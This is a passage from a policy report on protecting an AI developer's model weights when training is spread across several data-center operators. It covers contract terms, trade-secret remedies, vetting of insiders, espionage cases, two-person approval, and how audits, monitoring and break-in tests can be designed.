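Meta's right to leave if a direct competitor buys CoreWeave is valuable, but it doesn't cover a sale to a foreign government's investment fund. A consortium contract should let the developer leave if any buyer that fails its screening acquires the operator, and should require the operator to give early notice of a sale.

Suspension can be more harmful in a consortium than in an ordinary lease, because one operator can halt a whole sharded run. The CoreWeave–OpenAI contract is the better model here. CoreWeave may suspend service for a legal order, a regulator's binding demand, agreed maintenance, events outside its control or unpaid bills. If OpenAI wants to challenge an order from a court or the police, CoreWeave must help. The developer also needs a right to suspend, so that it can halt work at a site as soon as it suspects a theft.

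Exit rights should let the developer leave over a security failure without paying for the rest of the term. Infobae reports that Anthropic can generally leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only over serious breaches that the supplier fails to correct, and that it must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. An operator can't correct a leak, so the contract should treat the loss of a shard, or a refusal to allow an inspection, as grounds for leaving immediately.

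A developer may prefer to cut back its use of an operator before leaving altogether. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google can terminate its contract with SpaceX, or take fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX misses a delivery date in September 2026. A consortium's contracts could include the same choice if an operator fails to finish security work on time.

After an exit, the operator should keep its machines running long enough for the developer to move the shard. OpenAI's contract provides for such a transition period, but CoreWeave redacted its length.

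### How contracts preserve trade secret rights

The main US statute on theft of business secrets is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It protects information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year applies nearly the same test. The weights of a closed model should easily meet both tests.

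A developer that puts readable weights on an operator's machines could lose trade secret protection altogether if the operator has no duty to keep them secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that owners lose their property right in a secret if they disclose it to people who have no obligation to protect it. The duty also needs to last as long as the secret does, because some US courts have refused to protect information after a confidentiality agreement expired. OpenAI's contract lists confidentiality among the sections that remain in force after the contract ends. Meta's filed contract has a survival clause that doesn't say which sections survive, perhaps because of a drafting error.

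The developer also has to consider whether the other operators must still keep the weights secret if one of them leaks them. Confidentiality agreements usually exclude information that has become public. Some apply this exception unless the recipient itself was to blame, so a leak by one operator would free the others to use the model. CoreWeave's contracts exclude only information that became public "without breach of any obligation" to its owner. Under that wording, the other operators would probably still have to treat the leaked weights as secret.

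A well-worded contract may not protect the developer if nobody follows it. A thief's lawyers could argue that the developer never used its inspection rights, or that it could have rented machines with confidential computing. It is unclear whether the second argument would succeed. The law requires reasonable measures, not the best available ones, but what counts as reasonable could change once most large operators offer the technology.

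### What a court can award

Under the US act, a court can forbid the use or disclosure of the secret. It can award the owner's losses plus any additional gain the thief made, or set a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount and make the thief pay the owner's legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, it can order officers to seize property before hearing the other side, which could be very useful if an operator holds the only stolen copy.

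The EU directive requires national courts to be able to issue similar orders, including the destruction of files and the recall of products that benefited significantly from the secret. Damages must reflect the actual harm. Courts can consider lost profits and the infringer's unfair profits, or award a lump sum based on the royalties a licence would have cost. The directive doesn't require multiplied damages, although a member state may offer stronger protection.

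Compensation often covers only part of the loss. In 2011, the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel recruited an engineer at AMSC, its American supplier, to steal AMSC's control software. A US judge later put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. Sinovel agreed in 2018 to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of those losses, and the court fined it $1.5 million.

Even full compensation can't make a leaked model secret again. In January 2024, a language model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral could in principle have sued the customer, but it couldn't have taken the model back from everyone who had downloaded it.

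### Liability caps and deterrence

A cap on liability affects how much an operator will spend to prevent a leak. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta both cap its liability for poor security but not for breaches of confidentiality. If weak security let a thief in, OpenAI could try to argue that CoreWeave had also breached confidentiality, so the cap wouldn't apply. Meta would have a harder time making that argument, because under its contract a security breach doesn't count as a confidentiality breach.

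For an operator that considers stealing the model itself, the penalty is a deterrent if

$$pL > G,$$

where p is the chance that someone catches the operator and proves the theft, L is what the operator would then lose, and G is what it would gain.

Suppose p is 10% and liability is capped at $1 billion. The expected penalty is then $100 million, which may be much less than the model is worth to a competitor. If the operator would also lose a customer that pays $15 billion a year, losing one year of that business adds $1.5 billion to its expected loss. Anthropic's lease with SpaceX would have brought in $15 billion a year at its original price, which Willison quotes from SpaceX's prospectus.

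Lost revenue overstates the harm to the operator, which would save some costs and could rent the machines to someone else. For illustration, the table assumes a gain of $1 billion and, in the second row, a profit of 20% on the lost revenue.

| What the operator loses if caught | Total loss | Expected loss at p = 10% | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped damages | $1 billion | $100 million | Even certain detection only equals the gain |
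| Damages and one year's profit | $4 billion | $400 million | More than 25% |
| Damages and one year's revenue | $16 billion | $1.6 billion | More than 6.25% |

The prospect of losing repeat business may deter an operator more than capped damages do, even counting only the lost profit. Because this deterrent weakens towards the end of a lease, the developer could hold back part of the final payment until well after deletion. However, courts may refuse to let the developer keep that money after a breach if the amount is out of proportion to the likely harm.

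The Sinovel case shows the risk of relying too much on business ties. Sinovel was AMSC's largest customer, but once it had stolen AMSC's software, it no longer needed to buy it. Stolen weights wouldn't replace an operator's rental income in the same way, but an operator with its own AI products might still expect to gain more from the weights than from the rent.

If the theft is deliberate, the operator could also owe more than the cap. The OpenAI contract has no cap for wilful misconduct or gross negligence. New York law governs both contracts, and New York courts generally won't enforce a cap in such cases. What the developer recovers then depends in practice on whether it can prove the theft and whether the operator can pay. If the operator is a subsidiary with few assets, the developer should ask the operator's parent company to guarantee the debt.

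An employee who sells access doesn't directly bear the damages or the lost business. Suppose a technician earns $100,000 a year and expects to work for another 20 years. A 10% chance of getting caught and losing all of those earnings is an expected loss of $200,000, and a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could easily offer more. Prison is a stronger threat, but it deters only people who think they might be caught. US sentences run up to 10 years for stealing trade secrets, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government.

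### The best case for contracts

Contracts probably improve security more by organising everyday work than by creating the threat of a lawsuit. They can specify who does each task, such as updating the firmware or answering an alarm at night, which makes it harder to shirk. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave makes CoreWeave responsible for investigating incidents in its own systems and OpenAI responsible for investigating those in the software it runs on them.

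A contract can also have the developer pay for controls that an operator wouldn't buy for itself. Suppose a control costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1%. If a leak would cost the developer $10 billion but the operator's liability is capped at $1 billion, the control saves the developer $100 million a year on average and the operator only $10 million. The control is therefore worth buying for the developer but not for the operator. Under the CoreWeave–OpenAI contract, OpenAI can request stricter security as a new feature and pay its cost plus a margin.

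Finally, a contract can give the developer the right to enter an operator's building, read its logs and question its staff, which it normally lacks. The developer needs this right because a signed contract is weak evidence of good security. Even defence suppliers have failed to meet security terms they signed. Meta's contract with CoreWeave lets Meta cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if CoreWeave doesn't cooperate with reasonable questions about its security. A consortium should go further and make any refusal to admit an inspector a breach of contract, since a refusal is much easier to prove than a theft.

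## Vetting and limiting the people with access

An operator signs the contract as a company, but individuals log in to its machines, repair them and guard the doors. The developer needs to know who those people are and which of them it can check itself. It also has to organise their work so that it doesn't lose the model if it trusts the wrong person.

### Who can reach the machines

A data center usually contains people from several employers, and the developer has real influence over only some of them.

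| Group | What a dishonest member could do | Usual employer | Who can vet them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers | Copy weights, settings and code through their normal accounts | The developer | The developer |
| System administrators | Read memory, copy checkpoints, alter logs | The operator or a remote-management firm | The employer; the developer can interview named people if the contract allows it and they consent |
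| Repair technicians | Take drives, attach devices, read error messages | The operator or the server's maker | The employer, to a standard in the contract |
| Guards and cleaners | Let a thief in, plant a device | Often a contractor | The contractor, on terms the operator passes down |
| Firmware suppliers | Ship altered code that runs beneath the operating system | Chip and server makers | Only their own employers |
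| Builders and electricians | Hide a device or cable before the machines arrive | Construction firms | The operator, if it checks workers at the gate |

The developer knows least about the people who write firmware, the low-level software built into chips and servers. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to screen outside staff who have access to hardware development, but only a very large customer could get a chipmaker to agree. Hundreds of construction workers may have come and gone before the developer signs a contract, so inspecting the finished building is more practical than tracing them.

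A developer can lease bare machines and administer them itself. The administrators, who hold one of the most dangerous roles, are then the developer's own employees, and the developer vets them. The operator supplies the technicians and guards.

Insiders also differ in how they come to do harm. A planted employee applies for the job intending to steal. A turned employee starts out honest but changes later because of a bribe, a debt, a threat or a grievance. A careless employee gives a password to a convincing caller, and an obedient one copies the weights because the operator's management said to. Checks at hiring can catch the planted employee, and repeated checks may catch the turned one, but they do little about carelessness. An operator's own vetting also won't stop employees it has told to take the weights.

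### Five staff tiers in the SL5 draft

The draft standard for RAND's highest security level includes a vetting scheme for private companies. It gives every job a Sensitivity Level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how close the job comes to the protected models and the systems that guard them.

| Tier | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits; rescreening every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
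| SenL-2 | Disclosure form, similar monitoring | The same |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with references | Also to give notice of travel and follow dual-approval rules |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Interviews, intensive monitoring on restricted systems; rescreening every 13 months | Also special custodian procedures and restrictions after leaving |

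The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for national security jobs, covers past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. The private version relies on sources a company can lawfully use. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning sign from monitoring triggers an early rescreening.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting repair engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the site must log everything they do.

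The two-person rule requires many staff. Covering one position around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness, so keeping a pair on duty takes about ten. Four operators would need about 40 custodians in total, compared with about ten for a single site. The rule makes it harder for any one custodian to act alone, but it also increases the number of people in the most sensitive tier.

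Thiergart and colleagues call private-sector vetting "inherently limited". They think companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers before their vetting is good enough against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. They also leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, which is a large gap for a consortium that spans several countries.

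### What a government clearance adds

A private employer can buy court records and credit reports, call former managers and read public social media. Investigators for a US security clearance can do all of this and also search FBI files and other federal agencies' records, so they may learn that a candidate's business partner is a suspected intelligence officer, which no commercial background check would show. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while an applicant who lies to a private employer usually just loses the job. After granting a clearance, the government also continues to run automated checks of government and commercial records.

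A developer can't buy clearances for an operator's staff. According to RAND, an applicant must need classified information for official duties and have a government agency as sponsor. A private company's model weights aren't classified information. In Britain, the government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) allows approved contractors to sponsor workers for national security vetting, including workers elsewhere in their supply chain, but only for work that supports a government contract or certain classified defence contracts. An operator that already does such work may have cleared staff, and it makes sense for the developer to ask for them. However, a clearance doesn't permit the operator to share the government's findings with the developer.

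### What employment and privacy law forbids

In the United States, an employer that buys a background report needs the candidate's written permission and must give the candidate a copy before rejecting them because of it. California, where most leading US developers have their headquarters, goes further in its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. According to Just Security, an employer that commissions an investigative report must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, and the candidate can ask for the report.

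Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the candidate. He is right that a planted employee could learn from the report what gave them away. But the right to see a report also protects candidates whom an investigator has mistaken for someone else, and any large screening programme will wrongly flag many honest people.

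Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors in hiring, with narrow exceptions that include some security firms. For monitoring after hiring, Thiergart and colleagues list California's privacy law and Illinois's law on biometric data among the obstacles they haven't resolved.

European rules are tighter in several ways. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets employers process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law allows it. Employees' consent is rarely enough, because regulators doubt that they can freely refuse. In Germany, an elected works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. Most British employers can see only unspent convictions, meaning those recent or serious enough that the law still requires disclosure.

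A consortium therefore can't apply one vetting procedure everywhere. It can set a common minimum and restrict access wherever local law prevents a check. For example, if an operator can't lawfully monitor its administrators closely enough, the developer can administer that site itself.

### Government help since June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, may help American companies get around some of these limits. It directs the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, by October 3. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and better security for data centers.

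Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive vetting information to itself and give the company only a recommendation on whether to allow access. Congress could also exempt a few sensitive AI jobs from the California procedures and similar state rules. This would address Lyons's complaint, but the company would have to act on advice it can't check, and the employee would have trouble contesting it. It would also give the government influence over who works on a private model.

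The memorandum doesn't oblige any agency to vet anyone. It depends on available funds and creates no right that a company could enforce in court. Its reference to data centers suggests operators could take part, but it is unclear whether a developer could request checks on an operator's employees. An operator in another country would probably need help from its own government, and the developer would then have to decide how much to trust that government's recommendations.

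Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a more permanent system in which two federal agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for background investigations, would develop a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. Nevo accepts that this may require exceptions to employment law and cites US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules as a precedent. Those rules require private companies that run nuclear power plants to conduct FBI fingerprint checks and psychological assessments of anyone with unescorted access. A similar system for AI data centers would give operators better information than they can buy and hold all American operators to the same standard.

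### Why screening flags so many honest people

Even a good screen flags far more honest people than hostile ones when very few of the people it examines are hostile. Suppose 2,000 people work for the developer and its operators, 2 of them are hostile, and the screen catches 80% of hostile people but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it would flag 1.6 hostile people and about 100 honest ones, and miss 0.4 hostile people.

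The probability that a flagged person is hostile is

$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)},$$

where b is the share of hostile people, s the share of them that the screen catches and f the share of honest people it flags. With b at 0.1%, s at 80% and f at 5%, the answer is 1.6%. A developer that dismissed everyone with a flag would lose about 62 honest employees for each hostile one, and there would still be a 36% chance that at least one of the two hostile people had passed.

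A second screen of the same quality lets the developer choose which error it prefers:

| Rule | Honest people rejected | Hostile people missed, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 100 | 0.40 |
| Reject only people who fail both screens | 5 | 0.72 |
| Reject anyone who fails either screen | 195 | 0.08 |

These figures assume that the two screens make independent errors. A trained spy who can get through one interview can probably get through another, so the last row is too optimistic. Rescreening also adds false alarms. An honest person who goes through three screenings in just over two years has a 14% chance of at least one flag, if the results are independent.

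The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrated the same problem with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The example assumes a more accurate lie-detector test than the evidence on real screening supports. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 honest people also fail. If they set it to pass nearly all the honest people, 39 of them fail, but 8 spies pass. The first setting flags 16% of honest employees, which would mean about 320 false alarms among the 2,000 people in the earlier example, instead of 100.

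The National Research Council also pointed out that screening questions are vague because no particular event is under investigation. Someone asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not know what counts, and may feel dishonest while telling the truth. Vetting interviews have this problem too. Asking whether anyone has offered them money for access, or asked them about the site's layout, should produce clearer answers than asking about loyalty.

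Nobody knows what share of people are hostile. The Cato Institute (2021) estimated that a foreign-born person in the United States has about a 1 in 2.2 million chance each year of committing an espionage-related crime and being caught. At that rate, a workforce of 2,000 would produce about one discovered spy every 1,100 years. But the estimate covers the whole foreign-born population, most of whom have nothing worth stealing, and leaves out spies who were never caught. An intelligence service that wants a model's weights will target the people who can reach them. The true number may be higher or lower than two in 2,000, but false alarms would outnumber real ones even if it were ten times higher.

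So a flag should lead to a closer look, and perhaps to temporary work away from the weights. If the flagged person works for an operator, the developer can refuse them access to the model, but the operator decides whether they keep their job, under local law.

### What known spies had in common

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US government research group, has studied American spies since the 1980s. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) links the center's founding to the events of 1985, when the authorities arrested a record 11 Americans for espionage. One of them was John Walker, who had betrayed the US Navy's codes for 20 years. His ring included his brother, his son and a friend, so it is unsafe to assume that two people with access are independent of each other.

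By 2008 PERSEREC's database covered 173 people, according to beSpacific, a legal research site. An earlier study by Herbig, published that year, found that 37% of the American spies active since 1990 had no security clearance. Two-thirds had volunteered, and 80% received no payment. Checks on debts and unexplained income would therefore have missed many of them. Secrecy News reports from the same study that 65% were born in the United States, so nationality would have been a poor filter as well. (The database covers only American citizens and can't show how often foreign employees spy.)

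The Washington Times (2008) reports that nine of the 11 most recent cases in that study involved people with clearances. Three of the nine had hidden part of their past or used false identities or documents, so better checks might have caught them. Four of the 11 had serious mental or emotional problems, which can develop long after hiring.

The database doesn't measure how many spies the clearance system kept out, since it can't include people who were rejected or who never applied because they expected to fail. It therefore can't show that clearances are ineffective. Theft from companies may also follow a different pattern, since a commercial rival can pay well.

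### Four cases

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had a top-secret clearance when he copied classified files and gave them to journalists in 2013. Reuters reported that he had obtained passwords from colleagues, which he denied. The NSA then announced a two-person rule for its system administrators and plans to eliminate about 90% of their positions. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access and did not consistently lock its server racks. If a spy agency couldn't fully carry out these reforms after such a serious leak, commercial operators will probably struggle with them too.

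Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, also had a top-secret clearance. He shared classified documents in an online chat group and received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024. His supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job and warned him, but they failed to report everything they saw. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people. In a consortium, an operator's supervisors would have even less reason to tell the developer about a colleague's odd behaviour unless the contract required it.

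Linwei Ding worked on Google's AI supercomputers, so he had much the same access as an operator's engineers. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*, prosecutors accused him of uploading 500 files over a year while a Chinese company secretly paid him $14,800 a month. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files concerned the computing system's design and software, not model weights, and small files are much easier to take unnoticed. Prosecutors also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China. If employees scan each other's badges, badge records are weak evidence of who was in the building.

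In the most recent case, which is still unproven, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that staff found the recorder on September 30, about two days after someone had plugged it into the back of a television. The complaint describes searches of executives' calendars and a second recorder in the engineer's bag. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that OpenAI found no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, and that the complaint doesn't explain why he wanted the recordings.

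If the charge is true, the target was conversations, which the controls on weights would not protect. OpenAI could review its own camera footage and put a new camera in the room. A developer isn't free to do either in an operator's building, so it should not discuss its training methods there.

### Fewer people and no permanent logins

Limiting the number of people with access reduces the risk from hostile employees whom no screening would catch. Suppose only 200 of the 2,000 employees can reach the weights, and hostile people are no more common among them than elsewhere. After screening, the expected number of undetected hostile people with access falls from 0.4 to 0.04. Achieving this through screening alone would require catching 98% of hostile people instead of 80%. The real benefit is smaller because a planted employee will try to join the group with access. Limiting access also reduces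 the insider risk that grows with headcount.

Spreading the work over several operators makes it harder to reduce the number of people with access. Each site needs its own night shift and holiday cover, however small its share of the model. Operators also define access differently. One may count only administrators, while another includes everyone with a key to the room. The developer should define access itself and ask each operator for the names of everyone who has it.

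Administrators also don't need permanent logins to machines that hold weights. They can request access for a specific repair and get a login that expires after an hour. This makes a stolen password less useful and unusual requests easier to notice. But a thief can copy a shard in far less than an hour, so the approval also has to limit which commands the person can run.

If each operator runs its own system for issuing logins, its administrators may be able to approve their own access. The developer could instead run one system for all the sites, though a break-in there could open every one of them. A single developer-run system still seems better when the operator is one of the suspected adversaries, provided the developer guards it as carefully as its checkpoints. Operators will also want an emergency account for when the link to the developer fails, and its use should set off an alarm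 at the home site.

### Approval by two people

Under dual approval, two people must authorise a sensitive action, such as copying a checkpoint. Thiergart and colleagues recommend enforcing this rule in software, for example by splitting a cryptographic key, and require at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in operations on the weights. They also reproduce US government guidance to consider rotating the people involved to make collusion harder.

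Private organisations already work this way. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which manages the main signing key for the internet's domain name system, does most of its key management by hand, according to PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025). Its staff can't use the key without at least three of seven outside volunteers, who come from different countries. Each volunteer keeps a physical key to a safe deposit box inside the facility, and these boxes hold the cards that activate the equipment.

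Two-person approval can fail even when hostile people are rare, because thieves choose their partners, as Walker did, and honest partners get tired. If 1 person in 1,000 is hostile, a random pair has about a one-in-a-million chance of consisting of two hostile people, but the real risk is much higher. If an approver accepts 30% of requests without reading them, a thief who can make four attempts without raising an alarm has a 76% chance of getting one through. Refused requests therefore need investigation, and the second person must understand the work well enough to object.

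If the operator itself may be the thief, one of the two approvers should work for the developer, since one manager at the operator can instruct two of its own employees. Someone from the developer should also be physically present, although covering every site around the clock takes about five people per operator. A cheaper compromise is to lock the machine room when nobody from the developer is there and allow only emergency entry, on camera.

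### Repairs and failed drives

Repairs give outsiders a legitimate reason to touch the machines. Meta reports about 11 interruptions a day for every 8,000 accelerators in its Prometheus cluster. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have nearly 140 a day. If a tenth of them needed an hour's visit by a technician and an escort, the visits would take 28 hours of staff time every day. Escorts with so much routine work will be tempted to look away.

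The developer can rely less on escorts by removing secrets from a faulty machine before repairs begin. The developer's software takes the machine out of the training run and clears its memory, and the technician disconnects the power before opening the case. The escort then checks that the technician works on the right machine, fits parts from sealed stock and leaves nothing behind. Remote diagnosis needs separate limits because the manufacturer's engineers may ask for a memory dump, which could contain weights.

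A failed drive may still hold readable data. Storage systems usually spread a checkpoint over many drives, so one drive is unlikely to contain a whole shard, but a patient technician could collect several drives. If a site has 5,000 drives and 1% fail each year, somebody handles a failed drive about once a week. The safest practice is to record each failed drive's serial number, keep the drive in a locked container and shred it on site while one person from the operator and one from the developer watch. Manufacturers often want faulty drives back under warranty, so the operator must pay extra to keep them or give up the replacement.

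Operators will do these jobs differently unless the developer requires one procedure. If one operator shreds drives the same day and another stores them for months until a disposal firm collects them, a thief who can choose between sites will target the second.

### People who work for more than one operator

The developer should also compare the staff lists of all the operators, because bribing one engineer who services all four sites could compromise all of them. The contracts should forbid anyone outside the developer's own small team from having access at more than one operator, and should apply the same rule to remote-support accounts.

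One operator may dismiss an administrator for copying files, and another may hire the same person a month later without knowing why they left. US nuclear plants share information about access decisions, so a plant can find out if another has rejected an applicant. The data-center operators could try something similar, but they would need a lawful basis for exchanging such records, and a shared blacklist would be hard to justify in Europe. The developer can avoid much of this difficulty by approving each person's access itself and keeping its own record of refusals, though it would still have to tell people what it holds about them where the law requires it.

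## Auditing the operators and checking their work

A contract can give the developer's inspectors the right to enter an operator's building, but they still have to know what to look for. Inspections are good at finding carelessness but much worse at finding a theft that the operator wants to hide.

### What auditors examine

Auditors read documents, interview staff, check samples of machines and records, and test controls while the site is running. Suppose an operator has promised to shred every failed drive on site. The written procedure shows only that someone has thought about the problem. In an interview, a night-shift technician may mention that the shredder has been broken since May. The auditors can pick 30 drives from the repair log and look for their serial numbers in the shredding records. They should also check that drives in the locked container of failed drives appear in the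 log, because a sample taken from the log can't include a drive that nobody logged. Finally, they can watch a technician replace a drive, though most people follow the rules when an auditor is present.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, which apply equally well to operators. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the peak of current practice in AI and the top two not yet feasible. A developer that distrusts an operator's management therefore can't yet buy an audit that would rule out significant deception by that operator.

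### General certificates and RAND's SL3 controls

Many operators already hold general security certificates, which differ in who sets the operator's requirements. FedRAMP and RAND both take their controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Standard | What it covers | Who chooses the controls | How assessors check them |
|---|---|---|---|
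| SOC 2 | Security, with optional topics such as availability and confidentiality | The operator, to meet general criteria | An accounting firm reports on a single date (Type 1) or a period of months (Type 2) |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The operator's system for managing information security | The operator, based on its own risk assessment and a reference list | A certificate lasts three years, with yearly visits |
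| FedRAMP High | Cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data | The US government, which requires about 400 controls | An independent assessor tests them yearly, and the provider scans for flaws every month |
| RAND's SL3 framework | Model weights, against organised cybercrime and insiders | RAND, which lists 262 controls | The developer would have to arrange its own audit |

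The operator also decides which of its buildings and services a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate covers. A certificate that covers only its head office doesn't help a developer that rents a data hall elsewhere. The developer should ask for the full SOC 2 Type 2 report, which lists the auditor's tests and any failures, and check that the report covers the site it rents.

The SL3 framework is a better starting point because it deals directly with theft of weights. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) matches its controls to 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls for organisations to introduce step by step in 6 to 12 months. That is at least twice as long as the three-month example run, so an operator has to start introducing them well before training begins.

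A simple pass or fail is unhelpful when the list of controls is long, because even a good operator will nearly always fail at least one. If each of the 262 controls has a 99% chance of working on the day of the audit, independently of the others, there is only a 7% chance that all of them work. The developer should decide in advance which failures would stop the run, such as an unknown administrator account, and which the operator would have a month to fix.

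### What the general standards miss in AI clusters

Most general security standards assume an ordinary corporate network, with a guarded boundary and moderate traffic inside it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) examined several of them, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and SP 800-53, and found that they were not designed for AI training. The network that joins the accelerators lacks the usual inspection points, and its traffic may be too heavy for standard monitoring tools. Pausing to investigate an alarm also wastes expensive computing time, which gives staff a reason to dismiss alarms.

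Checkpoints are another gap. Each one is a portable copy of the model or of a shard, but an auditor who follows a general standard may treat it as an ordinary backup and check mainly whether the operator can restore it. The analysis recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

The third gap is the management network, which administrators use to start, stop and update machines remotely. Each server has a small separate computer for this purpose, called a baseboard management controller. An attacker who takes over the management network can spread through the whole cluster, perhaps without leaving a trace in the servers' own logs. Auditors should therefore test this network separately.

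The analysis covers the simpler case of a data center with one owner and one tenant. A consortium adds links between firms, so its gaps are probably larger. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with NIST's catalogue and adapting it to AI clusters, as RAND did to build its SL3 controls. Thiergart and colleagues also argue that frontier AI needs its own data-center standards.

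### How many machines to inspect

Auditors rarely inspect every machine by hand. If a share m of the machines is misconfigured and the auditors examine n at random, the chance that they miss every bad one is about

$$(1-m)^n.$$

If 1% of machines are misconfigured, a random sample of 60 will include none of them 55% of the time, and a sample of 300 will include none 5% of the time. The size of the site hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The auditors need to draw the sample themselves, because an operator that chooses the machines will choose correctly configured ones.

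Each operator needs its own sample. If the auditors split 300 inspections equally among four operators, each gets 75. A problem that affects 1% of cases at one operator then has a 47% chance of going unnoticed.

Sampling is a poor way to find a single hidden device. If a thief has altered one machine out of 20,000, a sample of 300 has a 1.5% chance of including it, and the auditor still has to recognise the alteration. Against this kind of attack, it makes more sense to restrict who can open the machines and closely inspect any opened recently.

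### How long a problem lasts between visits

With one perfect audit a year, a lapse that begins at a random moment lasts six months on average before the auditors find it. Real audits miss things. If audits come at intervals of T and each has a chance d of catching the lapse, the average delay is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

If a problem affects 1% of machines, inspecting a sample of 300 once a year finds it after 6.6 months on average. Inspecting 25 machines every month takes the same number of inspections and cuts the average to about four months. With a yearly sample of only 60, the average is 20 months.

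Yearly audits look even less adequate for training runs. The example run lasts three months, so a yearly visit at a random date has about a one-in-four chance of falling within it. The developer should inspect each site just before the weights arrive and again during the run, without announcing the second date.

### Monitoring between visits

Software can check every machine's settings every few minutes and send the results to the developer's home site. This removes the sampling problem and most of the delay. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining such monitoring with occasional deep audits and extra reviews after major changes. They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. In a consortium, new firmware or a new maintenance contractor should trigger a review.

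The operator's administrators control the machines that send the reports, so they can alter the monitoring program to always report the approved settings, or remove an entry before it leaves the building. Immediately sending logs to the home site protects only the entries that arrive. The developer can have each entry include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which exposes later edits but not entries that were false when written.

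Some of these tricks become harder if the developer installs its own cameras, door sensors and network meters. It can then compare records that different people control. For example, a login from the machine-room console when the door sensor shows nobody inside should prompt a phone call. Missing data should also set off an alarm, since disconnecting a sensor is easier than forging its readings. The operator can still interfere with the equipment, but it has to get more things right to avoid detection.

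### Break-in tests

A red team is a group of testers who attack a system with the owner's permission. RAND (2024) lists red-teaming by outsiders among the measures that AI developers should adopt first. A useful test for a consortium would be to give the team a technician's badge and a 500 GB file of random numbers in place of a real shard, and ask it to get the file out of the building. The developer would learn whether the team succeeded, how long it took anyone to notice and whether the operator reported it.

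These tests check how several controls work together, which a checklist often doesn't. They also show whether monitoring detects a real attempt. However, if the operator's security staff know the date, the test reveals little about how security works on an ordinary night.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If ten independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also depends heavily on the testers' skill. RAND estimates that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states have more than an 80% chance. A good commercial team therefore can't show that a site would resist an intelligence service. No team can test whether the operator's management would order its own staff to copy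 the weights.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An operator normally chooses and pays the firm that audits it, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, conducted with the state's regulator.

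The existing system had strict rules. Auditors needed certification, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants in the control group reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors evidently didn't take all of them.

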